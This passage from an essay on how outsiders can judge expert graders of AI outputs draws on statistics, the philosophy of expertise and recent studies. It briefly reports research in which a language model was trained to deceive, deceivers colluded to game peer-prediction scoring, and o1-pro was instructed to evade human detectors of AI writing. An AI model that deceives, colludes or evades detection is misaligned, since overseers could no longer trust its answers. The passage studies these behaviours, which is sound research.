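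Suppose a doctor gets 17 out of 20 test cases right, or 85%. Coin tossing would produce a score that high only about once in 780 attempts, so the doctor is almost certainly not guessing. But the 95% confidence interval for the doctor's accuracy is roughly 62% to 97%, and a grader whose true accuracy was 62% would still get 17 or more right about one time in 40. A colleague who got 14 right has an interval of 46% to 88%, which overlaps the first so much that the evaluator can't say with any confidence which doctor is better.

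If the doctor had got 170 out of 200 right, the interval would be about 79% to 90%. A GDPval comparison takes roughly an hour, and at that rate 200 items would take each grader five weeks of full-time work.

If 17 of the 20 answers are safe and three are dangerous, a grader who passes everything also scores 17. The evaluator should therefore include plenty of safe and dangerous answers and report the grader's results on each kind separately.

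The answers also need a source other than expert opinion. Forum AI, the company behind Goldfarb and colleagues' method, gives candidates for its panels cases it has already scored, but it looks at how carefully they reason rather than whether their answers match. This is sensible if the scores are only other experts' opinions, because a test of matching would reward conformity. For example, the two pharmacists with the outdated handbook would have passed a test written by their teacher. But checking a grader's reasoning doesn't tell outsiders how often the grader was right.

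### The ratio of discrimination to inconsistency

Essay marks and criminal sentences have no known correct answers to check against. For fields like these, David Weiss and James Shanteau proposed a partial substitute for known answers in *Empirical assessment of expertise* (2003). They argued that a good judge must respond differently to different things (discrimination) and similarly to similar things (consistency). The Cochran–Weiss–Shanteau ratio divides a judge's discrimination by their inconsistency.

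To calculate it, the evaluator has each grader score the same outputs at least twice. In this invented example, two graders each give four answers a score out of ten, then score them again a month later.

| | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 | Answer 4 | Discrimination | Inconsistency | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grader A | 2, 2 | 5, 5 | 4, 6 | 8, 8 | 12 | 0.5 | 24 |
| Grader B | 4, 6 | 6, 4 | 5, 7 | 7, 9 | 4 | 2 | 2 |

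Grader A's average scores for the four answers are 2, 5, 5 and 8, which average 5. The squared distances from 5 are 9, 0, 0 and 9, which add up to 18. We double this because there were two rounds of grading, then divide by three (one less than the number of answers) to get a discrimination of 12. Only answer 3 got different scores in the two rounds, each one point from their average. The two squared distances add up to 2, and dividing by the four answers gives an inconsistency of 0.5.

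When a grader scores the same outputs twice, a ratio of F corresponds to an intraclass correlation of (F − 1) / (F + 1) between the first and second scores, which is 0.92 for grader A and 0.33 for grader B. The ratio therefore measures a grader's reliability on a particular set of outputs and, like the intraclass correlation, falls when those outputs are all about equally good.

Weiss and Shanteau say that a high ratio is necessary for expertise but not sufficient. Someone who graded answers by counting their words would be perfectly consistent, but the grades could still be invalid. In *Criteria for performance evaluation*, Weiss, Brennan and colleagues (2009) tested whether people who are good at a task tend to have higher ratios, using two tasks with known answers. Twenty students did sums and multiplications in their heads, with only a few seconds to look at each problem, and 12 golfers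 putted towards a target from nine places. The correlation between participants' rankings by accuracy and by ratio was 0.46 for arithmetic and 0.68 for golf.

These correlations are useful but too weak to identify the best individuals with much confidence, especially in groups this small. In both experiments, rankings by closeness to the group's average answer correlated highly with accuracy, which supports using agreement as a measure. But students who get a sum wrong mostly make different mistakes, so their errors cancel out. Weiss and colleagues note that agreement would be a worse guide if everyone used the same faulty shortcut. An evaluator can use a low ratio to drop graders who contradict themselves, but needs known answers to find those who are consistently wrong.

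### Weighting experts by their scores

Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology, developed a method for combining experts' estimates of uncertain quantities, such as the chance that a valve fails. Analysts have used it to assess risks from nuclear plants and volcanoes. Each expert gives three numbers for every quantity: a low one that the true value has a 5% chance of falling below, a middle one that it has a 50% chance of falling below, and a high one that it has a 5% chance of exceeding. The experts do this for the quantities of interest and for a set of seed questions, whose answers are known to the analyst but not to the experts.

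If a perfectly calibrated expert answers 20 seed questions, about one true value should fall below the low number, nine between the low and middle numbers, nine between the middle and high numbers, and one above the high number. The counts below for the other two experts are invented.

| Where the true value falls | Perfect calibration | Careful expert | Overconfident expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below the low number | 1 | 1 | 5 |
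| Between low and middle | 9 | 8 | 5 |
| Between middle and high | 9 | 10 | 5 |
| Above the high number | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Calibration score | 1 | 0.97 | 0.0001 |

The *calibration score* is roughly the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by luck. Anyone can be well calibrated by giving uselessly wide ranges, so Cooke multiplies this score by an *information score*, which is higher for narrower ranges. The product is the expert's weight in the combined estimate, except that an expert whose calibration score falls below a cut-off gets no weight. Even a famous expert who was as overconfident as the one above would get practically no weight.

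Graders of AI answers usually return a pass or a fail rather than a range, but an evaluator can weight them in a similar way. Suppose that half the answers deserve to pass, that the graders' errors are independent, and that each grader is as accurate on good answers as on bad ones. The best weight for the vote of a grader who is right with probability a is then ln(a / (1 − a)). A grader who is right 95% of the time gets a weight of 2.94, and one who is right 65% of the time gets 0.62, so one excellent grader should outvote four mediocre ones. But evaluators rarely know a this precisely. For the doctor who got 17 out of 20 right, the interval allows any weight from about 0.5 to 3.4.

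### People who can spot AI writing

Researchers know the right answers for one kind of expert verdict on AI text, which is whether a person or an AI wrote it. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust detectors*, had people read 300 articles and make this judgment about each one. Half came from American newspapers and magazines. A language model wrote the other half, each with the same title and subtitle as one of the human articles and about the same length.

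Nine people judged the first 60 articles. Four never used language models, or used them only for tasks other than writing. They caught 57% of the AI articles but also flagged about 52% of the human ones, which is close to guessing. The other five, who often used the models for writing and editing, caught 93% and wrongly flagged fewer than 5%. Average confidence on a scale from 1 to 5 was 4.0 in the first group and 4.4 in the second, so a reader who went by confidence would have trusted both.

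The successful readers had no special qualification in detection. One of the first five people Russell and colleagues tested did almost perfectly, so they recruited four others with a similar background, who all did well too. The researchers gave them no feedback, but their ordinary work probably had, since someone who edits ChatGPT's drafts every day knows where the drafts came from. These five then judged the other 240 articles, and their majority vote was wrong on only one of the 300.

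The readers also explained each verdict. About 53% of the explanations mentioned vocabulary, such as "crucial" and "testament", and 36% mentioned sentence patterns, such as lists of exactly three things. Others mentioned a lack of surprise or quotations that all sounded alike. The readers used different methods, and only one noticed how often AI articles included someone called Emily or Sarah, although well over half of the articles by GPT-4o and Claude did.

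Russell and colleagues then paid the five readers for lists of their clues and combined the lists into a guidebook. They gave it to o1-pro, an OpenAI model, and told it to write 30 articles that would fool a reader who followed the guidebook. The five readers' majority vote still caught all 30. GPT-4o, used as a detector, caught 57% of o1-pro's ordinary articles without the guidebook and 80% with it. Even with the guidebook, it caught only one of the 30 disguised articles.

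So the readers must have used something that was not on their lists. They could put some of it into words once they had an article in front of them. For example, they noticed that the disguised articles called people "Dr." or "Prof." much more often than journalists do. GPT-4o may also have used the guidebook badly, and the researchers did not test the guidebook on human beginners. But we can decide whether to believe the five readers without settling these questions, because their record is good either way.

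### When the known items are the easy ones

One of the five readers had a record that would satisfy most evaluators, correctly classifying 172 of the 180 articles in the first three batches (an interval of about 91% to 98%). Then the researchers switched to o1-pro. The reader detected five of its 30 ordinary articles and none of the 30 disguised ones, and was right on only 64 of the 120 articles in the last two batches, barely better than chance. This reader took contractions and slang as signs of a human writer, and o1-pro used both. The panel as a whole stayed accurate because the other four readers relied on other clues.

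A confidence interval applies only to items like the ones in the test, and known-answer items are unlikely to be typical. Evaluators can establish a correct verdict most easily when the error is plain, which is when outsiders least need experts. Evaluators who plant errors can plant only the kinds they think of. Similarly, mercury and alcohol thermometers that agree in melting ice and in boiling water can differ by several degrees in between, because the two liquids expand differently.

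Kahneman and Klein think that most professionals are skilled at some parts of their work and not at others, which they call *fractionated expertise*. Auditors may be good with hard data such as unpaid bills but much worse at spotting signs of fraud. Weather forecasters do better with temperature than with hail. Neither the professionals nor the people watching them can easily tell where the skill stops. The graders in the earlier example would score 82% on a test that left out the outputs with misleading layouts, although their overall accuracy was 63%.

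An evaluator can reduce this problem by planting errors of increasing subtlety. If a lawyer catches 95% of the gross errors, 80% of the moderate ones and 60% of the subtle ones, readers should expect a lower rate for even subtler ones. Past cases that baffled good doctors until a biopsy settled the diagnosis would make harder test items than invented cases. The evaluator should also repeat the test whenever the graders start on a new model, as Russell and colleagues did. Even easy items can identify unreliable graders, because a grader who misses a tenfold overdose is unlikely to do better with a subtle drug interaction.

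Tests with known answers don't help with questions that have no answer apart from people's judgement, such as which of two passages is better written. A strict defender of the third view would have to say nobody has earned standing to grade literary quality, including the trained readers whose verdicts changed so much when the text changed. A more lenient defender might accept those readers' record on related questions that do have answers, such as whether a passage is by a given author or an imitator. But this assumes that skill at one kind of question carries over to another, which fractionated expertise gives us reason to doubt.

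The results of such a test are also hard for outsiders to check. The test works only if graders cannot recognise the known-answer items, so whoever runs it has to keep them secret. A reader who learns that a grader got 170 out of 200 right usually can't see the items, and has to take the organisation's word that its answer key was correct and that the items were as hard as the real work.

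## Fourth view: outsiders must rely on trust in experts

Readers of a medical rubric have to trust the doctors who chose its criteria, just as readers of a hidden test's results have to trust whoever ran it. According to the fourth view, outsiders cannot avoid this kind of trust. A check can move their trust from one group of people to another, but someone who lacks the skill must eventually take somebody's word. Outsiders should therefore ask which experts and institutions deserve their trust. If they used only what they could check themselves, they would lose much of what experts know.

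### Taking other people's word

In his 1985 paper "Epistemic Dependence", the philosopher John Hardwig pointed out that even experts know most things on the word of others. One of his examples is a physics paper with 99 authors, none of whom could have carried out the whole experiment. Many would not have known how their colleagues arrived at a particular number. Their trust was reasonable, because a physicist who insisted on checking everything would never have got a result.

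Hardwig concluded that laypeople can gain knowledge from experts, but that they rely on experts blindly. Levy (2024) explains in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* that, on this view, people who trust the right experts gain knowledge but are lucky to have trusted well.

Goldman (2001) objects in *Experts* that a novice who lacks an expert's reasons may still have reasons to think the expert has good ones. A juror who did not see a crime can find out whether each witness was there and has good eyesight. If someone in the street states a sophisticated theorem, a listener has more reason to believe it if the speaker is a mathematics professor than if the speaker is a nine-year-old.

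### Choosing between two panels

Suppose a hospital manager with no medical training reads two reports on a chatbot's advice to patients leaving hospital. Panel A, five professors of medicine recruited by the developer, judged 90% of the answers safe. Panel B, 12 ward doctors recruited by a patients' charity, judged 70% of the same answers safe. Goldman lists five sources of evidence a novice might use in such a case: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, credentials and other appraisals of their expertise, their interests, and their track records.

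Panel B might argue that an answer about blood thinners is unsafe because it never mentions the kidneys. The manager can see that the word is missing but can't tell whether the omission is dangerous. Goldman calls a statement *exoteric* if outsiders can check it and *esoteric* if checking it takes expert knowledge. An expert's argument usually depends heavily on esoteric statements. If Panel B answers every criticism and Panel A leaves B's criticisms unanswered, the manager may still infer that B probably knows more about the question. Goldman warns that quick and polished replies are a much weaker sign of expertise, because skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can produce them too. Levy expects well-prepared debaters to outshine genuine experts every time, unless the experts also debate well. Either panel could now have a language model draft a fluent reply to every criticism.

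Panel B also has more members, but how much this matters depends on how they reached their verdicts. Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever he says, so their agreement adds nothing to his opinion. Suppose each grader calls an answer unsafe 80% of the time when it is unsafe and 20% of the time when it is safe, and the manager starts out thinking the two are equally likely. One "unsafe" verdict raises the probability that the answer is unsafe to 80%, and a second, independent one raises it to 94%. If the second grader copies the first, the probability stays at 80%. Coady replies in *When experts disagree* that agreement between people who are not independent can sometimes count as evidence. For instance, followers who choose their leader carefully provide some evidence by their choice.

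Levy objects that outsiders can't tell how much dependence among experts is too much. Scientists have to rely on one another, and a biologist may reasonably ignore a line of research because colleagues have abandoned it. People who reject climate science call the same behaviour groupthink, and it takes knowledge of the field to show that they are wrong. The hospital manager has an easier task, because whoever organises a panel can make the graders work separately and report that they did. But graders who work separately may still share assumptions from their training.

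Goldman says that credentials are also a form of agreement, because examiners pass candidates who have mastered the methods and facts that the examiners accept. American courts used a similar idea from 1923 to 1993, when they judged scientific testimony by whether its basis was generally accepted in its field. In the manager's case, the professors have more prestigious titles and the ward doctors probably discharge more patients, but neither group has a qualification in grading chatbots.

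The developer gains from a high score, and a charity may attract donations by raising the alarm, so neither panel's sponsor is neutral. A good track record would be more helpful. If Panel B had warned that an earlier chatbot would lead patients to stop a drug too soon, the manager could check whether patients did so. Goldman points out that outsiders can sometimes check an expert's claim later even if they couldn't when it was made, as when a car starts after a mechanic has diagnosed and fixed the fault. Most graders have no such record, and the third view's tests with known answers are an attempt to give them one.

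Levy agrees that people use these kinds of evidence and that the evidence is useful, but denies that a novice can use it to justify trust from scratch, because that would take judgements that require the field's own expertise. Levy compares this to *epistemic trespassing*, in which an expert in one field makes confident judgements about another. The evidence can, however, extend trust that someone already has. A manager who trusts the national college of physicians can use its endorsement of Panel B, while someone who thinks the college is corrupt may count the endorsement against B. The evidence therefore helps least when people have no idea whom to trust or already trust the wrong side. Levy recommends that we stop looking for a method novices can use and promote better trust instead.

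This view seems right about public controversies in which both sides can produce articulate people with doctorates, but it is too pessimistic about grading, where outsiders can check some of the facts that matter. The manager needs no medical knowledge to find out whether the graders knew which company's chatbot they were grading. If they did, the manager has good reason to discount their verdicts, though it is much harder to say by how much.

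### Fields without an outside test

In *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers*, Nguyen calls a field *obvious* if outsiders can recognise its successes and *subtle* if only experts can. Particle physics is subtle, but nuclear engineers depend on it, and anyone can see whether a reactor works. Outsiders can therefore trust the engineers because their reactors work, and trust the physicists because the engineers rely on them. A *cognitive island* is a subtle field with no such link to an obvious one. Nguyen thinks ethics and the arts are likely examples.

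Outsiders can check grades of code against whether the programs run and, less directly, grades of medical answers against whether patients recover. There may well be no similar outcome for checking grades of short stories. If so, someone who knows nothing about fiction has no way to pick out a good judge of it.

Some philosophers have inferred that expert advice is useless on an island, where only experts can identify other experts, because experts don't need the advice. Nguyen disagrees, because most people who want advice already have some skill. If a friend keeps pointing out details in paintings that you missed, and you can then see that they matter, you have reason to think she sees more than you do. But people with poor judgement tend to choose advisers who share it, and those advisers then make it worse. Nguyen calls this a *runaway echo chamber*, and it can trap even diligent, honest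 people. A developer whose staff admire ornate prose could hire graders who also admire it, train a model on their verdicts, and think the results are good.

Islands also lack what Nguyen calls a public license, an accepted way of identifying experts, which could settle disputes. If two panels disagree about whether a chatbot's answers on euthanasia are morally sound, conservative and liberal readers will probably each trust the panel that agrees with them.

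Harry Collins and Robert Evans offer some hope of bridging such gaps. In *Rethinking Expertise* (2007), they argue that people can learn to discuss a field as its members do without being able to do the work, an ability they call *interactional expertise*. Collins, a sociologist, had spent years among physicists who search for gravitational waves. In one test, he and a physicist answered the same questions about the field, and other gravitational-wave physicists could not tell which answers were his. Goldman similarly allows that someone who knows a field's evidence and debates thoroughly can be an expert in a weak sense, even if they are largely wrong about its main questions.

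An evaluator could, for example, ask an experienced medical journalist to watch a panel and report on how it handled disagreements. Readers would have to trust the journalist, but they might find a journalist's reasons easier to follow than a cardiologist's. However, someone who learned a field by talking to its members has probably also picked up their mistakes.

### What explaining themselves does to experts

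Nguyen, in *Transparency is Surveillance*, argues that making experts answer to the public can damage their work. The argument has four steps:

1. Public transparency requires experts to justify their actions to non-experts.
2. Many of their actual reasons are not available to non-experts. Some take training to assess, and others rest on trained perception, as when a paediatrician sees at a glance that a baby is ill.
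3. Experts therefore come under pressure to give reasons that non-experts can follow.
4. This pressure distorts what experts say and do.

The philosopher Onora O'Neill, whose 2002 lectures inspired the argument, worried that experts would respond by inventing acceptable reasons. Nguyen thinks the demand for reasons can also change how experts decide and think. A lawyer who has to justify every failing grade to the public might fail a memo because its whole strategy would irritate the judge, but write that the citations are badly formatted. If someone then starts checking her justifications, she may fail only memos with a fault that anyone can see. Eventually she may look only for such faults and stop thinking about strategy. Nguyen calls these stages deception, limitation and guidance.

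Nguyen's real-world examples are mostly public measures of success. For years, Charity Navigator rated American charities mainly on how little they spent on overheads, which pushed some of them to employ too few people. The US State Department rates countries' efforts against sex trafficking by counting arrests and convictions. If a country reduces trafficking by reducing poverty, it will convict fewer traffickers, and the State Department will count this as a failure.

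These cases suggest that outsiders may not avoid the problem by ignoring experts' reasons and testing only their results, because choosing the right test may also take expertise. Newspapers once reported that wine experts were frauds because they could not tell red wine from white. The tasters in the experiment were students, and the test was poor anyway, because some whites are rich and heavy and some reds are light. People who knew little about wine were the least likely to notice this flaw in the test.

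A second argument in the same paper concerns *intimate reasons*, which only members of a particular community can fully appreciate, usually because they share an experience. Nguyen describes a university that staffed a support programme for LGBTQ+ students with members and allies of that community, because they understood the harassment the students faced. When the staff proposed spaces for LGBTQ+ students only, the administrators understood the reasons but did not appreciate how strong they were, and worried more that such spaces would be discriminatory. If the staff must give reasons that convince everyone, the university loses the understanding it hired them for. Similarly, a grader who has suffered a particular kind of abuse may see that a chatbot's polite reply would hurt another victim, but be unable to convince people who haven't suffered it.

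Both arguments assume that the reasons experts can't explain are often good ones. Research comparing clinicians with formulas gives some reason to doubt this, at least for predictions. Nguyen does not claim that experts are always right, and accepts that bias and corruption also flourish where outsiders can't see. Nguyen recommends a compromise that varies with the stakes, and regards oversight by fellow experts as the least damaging kind.

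### Ranking experts by whose answers they can predict

It would help if outsiders could rank experts without understanding their answers. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, ICLR 2026) adapts *peer prediction*, a method economists and computer scientists developed to encourage honest answers when nobody can check them. The idea is that someone who understands a problem can often guess what mistake other people will make, but people who make the mistake can't guess the right answer.

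Their slides illustrate this with a puzzle about how many times a circle of radius 1 turns as it rolls once around the outside of a circle of radius 3. The answer is four, because the centre of the rolling circle travels around a circle of radius 4. Three seems obvious because the larger circumference is three times the smaller. The people who wrote the 1982 SAT, an American college admissions test, got this problem wrong.

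Suppose Alice and Bob each answer the question and also predict what the other will say.

| | Own answer | Prediction of the other's answer | Prediction correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 4 | 3 | Yes |
| Bob | 3 | 3 | No |

The rule ranks Alice above Bob because she predicted his answer and he failed to predict hers. People can apply it without knowing anything about circles. Unlike a majority vote, it would still favour Alice if most people gave Bob's answer. It would also favour a pharmacist who had read the later trials over the two who relied on the old handbook, because she would correctly expect them to give 4 grams as the limit, and they would wrongly expect her to say the same.

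The rule would also favour many cranks. An astrologer may know exactly what an astronomer will say about a comet, even though the astronomer can't predict the astrologer's answer. The rule works only if everyone starts from the same beliefs and reasons correctly from them, which the astrologer does not. It also relies on honesty, because Bob could make himself unpredictable by giving random answers. When two real experts disagree but know each other's views well, each predicts the other correctly, so the rule can't rank them.

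Qiu and colleagues therefore use a version that is harder to cheat. A third party, which may be a small language model, estimates the probability of Bob's answer before and after reading Alice's. Alice's score is

log Pr(Bob's answer | Alice's answer) − log Pr(Bob's answer)

If her answer raises the probability from 20% to 40%, she scores log 2, or about 0.69. If it misleads the third party and lowers the probability to 10%, she scores −0.69. Each participant takes a turn in each position. Qiu and colleagues show that if everyone shares the same starting beliefs, nobody can gain by lying while the others are honest. But they point out in their slides that someone who knows that she alone has a piece of information, like the pharmacist who has read the trials, gains nothing by reporting it. They suggest using a large and varied group, so that nobody can be sure of being the only one who knows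 something, but describe this as a heuristic rather than a robust solution.

They tested the method on language models, using about 37,000 questions from 85 subject areas. In one experiment, they trained an 8-billion-parameter model to deceive, then retrained it to prefer answers with high peer-prediction scores. This restored most of its lost accuracy, even though the model that produced the scores was about 60 times smaller. The method did well in some subjects and badly in others. The correlation between average score and average accuracy was 0.82 for biology and 0.80 for mathematics, but 0.02 for the humanities and −0.56 for general knowledge. Collusion is another weakness. In an experiment with four participants, the scores favoured the deceivers once they made up half the group, though a much smaller scoring model was generally less vulnerable to this.

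The method therefore works best in subjects where evaluators can usually write an answer key anyway. There is no evidence yet that it would identify the better grader of legal memos or short stories.

### Who hires the graders and who sees their verdicts

An organiser can influence a result through its choice of graders, even if they all grade honestly. Suppose eight doctors grade the same answers in a trial round and pass 62%, 66%, 70%, 74%, 78%, 82%, 86% and 90% of them, for an average of 76%. A company that kept the four most lenient doctors would report a pass rate of 84%, and a campaign group that kept the four strictest would report 68%. Either could do this unintentionally. The company, for example, might rehire the doctors whose criticisms it found reasonable.

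In 1999 Mark Friedberg and colleagues reported in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* that 38% of economic studies of new cancer drugs with nonprofit funding reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with only 5% of those with funding from drug companies. Some of the difference may not come from bias, since companies may choose to fund studies of their more promising drugs, but a reader who sees only the published conclusions can't tell whether this is the reason.

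The organiser also decides which kinds of people count as experts. Kahn and Kohli, in *Provocation on Expertise in Social Impact Evaluations of Generative AI (and Beyond)*, want evaluators to include people with experience of a problem as well as people with professional training. They had studied a programme in Togo that used mobile phone records to decide who should receive cash payments. Privacy specialists worried about surveillance, consent and whether individuals could be identified from the data. Villagers worried that their spouses, households or neighbours would see it. A panel made up only of specialists could have agreed with one another and still missed the villagers' concerns. Kahn and Kohli also found that they had to ask each group about what it knew. Villagers often responded with blank stares when asked to imagine uses for phone data, but they had plenty to say about who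 should see it.

Other people can look for such problems if they have the individual verdicts. From Panel A's 90% alone, the hospital manager can't tell whether all five professors passed about nine answers in ten, or whether some passed everything and one found serious problems. With the separate verdicts, another researcher could compare the graders' strictness and measure their agreement. Borgohain and Mariathas could study disagreement among HealthBench's physicians because OpenAI had released their individual verdicts. If Nguyen is right, graders who know that the public will read their comments may grade more defensively. An organiser could reduce this risk by publishing anonymous scores and showing the written comments only to other specialists.

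An independent panel, rather than the developer, chooses the graders and decides which results to publish. This works best if the panel chooses its graders before seeing how they grade and commits in advance to publishing whatever they find. Graders are also less independent if they want another contract from an AI company. They have the same motive as the regulators Nguyen mentions, who go easy on an industry because they hope to work in it later. Readers must still decide whether to trust the panel, which Nguyen describes as moving the same question up a level. But the panel is an improvement if it has less to gain from a particular answer than the developer does.

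### When a whole field is wrong

None of this would have helped with the two pharmacists and their outdated handbook. A charity with no stake in the result could have hired a hundred more pharmacists from the same school, and they would all have marked the correct dose wrong. Nguyen similarly argues that one philosophy department can check whether another has gone wrong, but its approval won't reassure a politician who suspects that all philosophy is worthless. Mizrahi, in *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*, adds that experts are vulnerable to much the same cognitive biases as novices, so training may not correct the errors a whole profession started with.

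Defenders of the fourth view can reply that an outsider who stops trusting a field must rely on their own opinion, which is usually worse. They can add that a field's own members often discover its mistakes. For centuries, European doctors bled patients who had pneumonia. In the 1830s the Paris physician Pierre Louis counted deaths among 77 patients and found that 44% of those bled in the first four days of the illness died, compared with 25% of those bled later. The comparison was crude, but it helped turn the profession against bleeding.

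This is a good reason to trust a field that keeps comparing its verdicts with results, but a much weaker reason to trust a cognitive island, where nobody can make the kind of comparison Louis made. His comparison also came too late for earlier patients. Someone who used Goldman's list to choose a doctor in 1800 would have found that the leading physicians argued fluently, largely agreed about bleeding and had the best credentials. Only their track record would have counted against them, and nobody had compiled it.

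## How much of expert judgement fits into written criteria

Expert chick sexers sort about 1,000 day-old chicks an hour, looking at each for less than half a second, and are right more than 98% of the time. They say that in many cases they have no idea how they decide (Horsey, 2002, *The art of chicken sexing*). Horsey quotes one whose colleague had told him, "There was nothing there but I knew it was a cockerel" (also quoted in Last Word on Nothing's *Thank God It's Sexy Friday*).

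Biederman and Shiffrar (1987), in *Sexing Day-Old Chicks*, showed untrained people 18 pictures of chicks' genitals and asked them to sex each chick. They did only slightly better than chance. The experimenters then gave them short instructions on where to look and told them to check whether a small structure there bulged outwards or was flat or hollow. When they judged the pictures again, they did about as well as a sample of experts.

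A sentence or two was enough to describe the difference between male and female chicks, which many experts could not explain. The instructions did not teach anyone the whole job of chick sexing, because people judged still pictures and did not have to handle a live chick or decide in half a second.

So a rule may exist even if an expert fails to state it. The second view requires only that somebody, not necessarily the expert, can write the criterion down. Its opponents have to show that no written criterion can capture some part of a good verdict, so that people can learn that part only from examples. A program can check some written criteria ("the code passes its tests"), while others need a reader ("the message explains what changed and why").

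### Collins's three kinds of tacit knowledge

In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), the sociologist Harry Collins describes *relational* tacit knowledge, which someone could readily write down but which goes unsaid because of how people deal with one another. An expert may be keeping it secret, may assume that everyone knows it, or may never have noticed that it matters.

*Somatic* tacit knowledge depends on the human body and brain. Collins's example is riding a bicycle. A physicist can write out how a rider keeps balance, but people can't work through the equations fast enough to ride by following them, though a machine might.

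*Collective* tacit knowledge belongs to a group, and people get it by living in the group. Riding a bicycle through city traffic, for example, requires knowing what a driver's glance means, which differs between cities and changes over time. Collins thinks this kind of tacit knowledge is the hardest to write down.

The rule for sexing chicks was relational knowledge, since a short conversation was enough to pass it on. The experts' speed is probably somatic, but speed matters less in grading, because a lawyer can take an hour over a memo. Collective knowledge is likely to be hard to capture in written criteria. For example, an editor may reject a phrase as a cliché because language models have been using it all year, and a rubric that lists this year's clichés will soon be out of date.

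### Forty-two tasks in seven fields

Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, tried to measure how much of people's preferences written criteria can capture. They collected 2.8 million texts and 317 million judgements on them. They took the judgements from choices people had already made, such as which papers a conference accepted, which code changes a project merged and which jokes Reddit users upvoted, and did not ask anyone to grade the texts. From this data they built 42 prediction tasks in mathematics, coding, law, academic research, journalism, fiction and humour.

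For each task, they built three predictors. One uses only programs. Another adds written criteria, which a language model scores by reading the text. The third is a language model with 8 billion parameters that they trained directly on the texts and the outcomes, along with the criterion scores. It can therefore pick up patterns that no criterion mentions. These are some of the most useful checks and criteria, paraphrased:

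| What people chose | A program can check | A reader can check from a criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Code changes to merge | No test that used to pass now fails | The message says what changed and why |
| Mathematics answers to accept | The formulas are correct | Every inference is warranted |
| Stories to upvote | The paragraphs suggest rising action | The rhythm holds when read aloud |

To score a predictor, take one text that people chose and one that they didn't. The AUC (area under the curve) is how often the predictor ranks the chosen text higher, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The share of preference that the criteria capture is

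(AUC with programs and criteria − 0.5) / (AUC of the trained model − 0.5)

For upvotes on stories in a Reddit writing forum, the written criteria score 0.665 and the trained model scores 0.792. Measured from a baseline of 0.5, the criteria achieve 0.165 / 0.292, or 57%, of the model's improvement. Spangher and colleagues call the remaining 43% the *articulability gap*. The *verifiability gap* is the improvement of the written criteria over the programs.

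A gap could appear just because the trained model uses clues unrelated to quality, such as a signature or the time of posting. The team searched for such clues and removed or adjusted for them. On the stories, this lowered the trained model's AUC by about 0.05, and they estimate that a complete search would lower it to 0.73.

A gap could also appear because nobody thought of the right criteria. The team used four automatic methods to propose criteria in rounds, then estimated the value of those still missing with *capture–recapture*, which ecologists use to estimate how many species they have not yet seen. If nearly every butterfly in today's net belongs to a species already in the collection, few species remain to be found. If G is the improvement from the last round and μ is the share of its proposals that were new, the criteria still undiscovered should add no more than

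G × μ / (1 − μ)

If the last round raised the AUC by 0.004 and a fifth of its proposals were new, the next round should add about a fifth of 0.004, the one after that a fifth of that amount, and so on, for a further gain of 0.001 in total. On the stories, going from 8 criteria to 144 raised the AUC from 0.607 to 0.665, with an estimated limit of 0.668. Even at that limit, the criteria would not capture 27% of the predictable preference, judged against the trained model's AUC of 0.73.

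The estimate assumes that the search finds the most valuable criteria first. A rare but important criterion could invalidate it. Spangher and colleagues checked this by cutting their searches short at 30 earlier points, and each time the later gains stayed within the bound.

Written criteria captured at least 85% of the predictable preference in coding, mathematics, journalism and law, compared with 61% to 85% in humour, fiction and peer review. Individual tasks varied more widely, and criteria missed up to 26% in one mathematics task and 28% in one coding task. Programs alone did much worse, capturing as little as 13% on some tasks. On a mathematics forum, correctness checks barely predicted which answer the asker would accept (an AUC of at most 0.55).

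| What people chose | Share that criteria capture |
|---|---|
| Stories for "best of" lists | All of it |
| Jokes to upvote | About 85% |
| Papers for prizes | 64% |
| Papers to accept | 61% |
| Papers to cite | 58% |
| Stories to upvote | 57% |

The jokes surprised the team, which had expected humour to be among the hardest fields to put into words. One of the strongest criteria was whether a joke misleads the listener and then reveals the truth.

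More usefully for expert grading, written criteria captured the most when experts picked winners from a pool and the least when a crowd voted. The gap also tended to be larger when more people took part in each decision (a correlation of 0.46 across 28 tasks). Spangher and colleagues consider this consistent with collective tacit knowledge, though they did not test that explanation directly. They also cite research on food-safety inspectors who applied the same written code to identical conditions and disagreed 60% of the time. Having inspectors review one another's work reduced the disagreement, but adding rules did not.

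The gaps affect which text ranks higher. When the criteria and the trained model disagreed about which paper was cited more, the trained model was right 4.4 times as often as the criteria. When they disagreed about which mathematics answer was accepted, it was right 1.4 times as often.

Two people read texts that scored much higher with the trained model than under the criteria, and looked for what the texts had in common. They mentioned clear writing, a twist at the end, and novelty, which came up especially when they compared a text with others in its field. They could name these qualities but found it hard to describe them further. Novelty is an especially awkward criterion because a grader can't judge it without knowing what other people have already written.

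### What a gap does and does not measure

Spangher and colleagues say they have not shown that the gap is tacit knowledge as a person holds it. They ruled out other explanations one at a time, including weak judges, badly worded criteria and poor ways of combining the scores, and the gap remained. No expert in any of the fields wrote a rubric for the study, and a good expert-written rubric might capture what the automatic search missed. The choices are also noisy evidence of quality, since citations measure attention and a project may reject good code that does not suit its plans.

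The high percentages need just as much care, because they are shares of what one fairly small model learned, and an expert may know a good deal more. When criteria capture "all" of the preference behind the best-of lists, it means the trained model added nothing beyond the criteria. The editors' taste could still include much that neither predictor captured.

A second difficulty, which matters more to the second view, is that the study counts a criterion as articulable if a language model can apply it, and the model already knows a lot about mathematics, law and jokes. "Every inference is warranted" is easy to write, but most people who read it could not use it to grade a proof. Another strong criterion for jokes was how likely people are to share them, which is close to asking for the judgement itself. Spangher and colleagues accept that how much is articulable depends on who is judging.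 So the 85% estimates how much one can state to a well-informed reader. The study didn't measure the share that an outsider could check, which is presumably lower.

### Criteria written before and after the fact

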